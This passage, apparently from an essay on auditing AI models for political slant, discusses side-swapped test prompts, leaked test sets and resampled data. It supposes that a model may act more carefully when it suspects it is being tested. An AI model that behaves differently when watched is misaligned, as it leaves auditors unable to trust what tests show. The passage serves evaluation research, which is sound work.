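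Side-swapping tests are probably the easiest to recognise. Few ordinary users ask for a case against the Affordable Care Act in the same words as a case for it, and Anthropic has published its test prompts, so later models may have seen them in training. Resampled data can look more natural, but only if it is prepared carefully. In early experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents noticed that the codebook described a larger dataset than the one they had, and spent part of the analysis trying to explain the difference. The researchers then changed the codebook to match each sample.

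If a model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested, a slant found in a test is still good evidence, because the model would probably be at least as slanted in ordinary use. Finding no slant is weaker evidence, but an auditor can strengthen it by replaying requests that real users have already made and changing only the side or the data.
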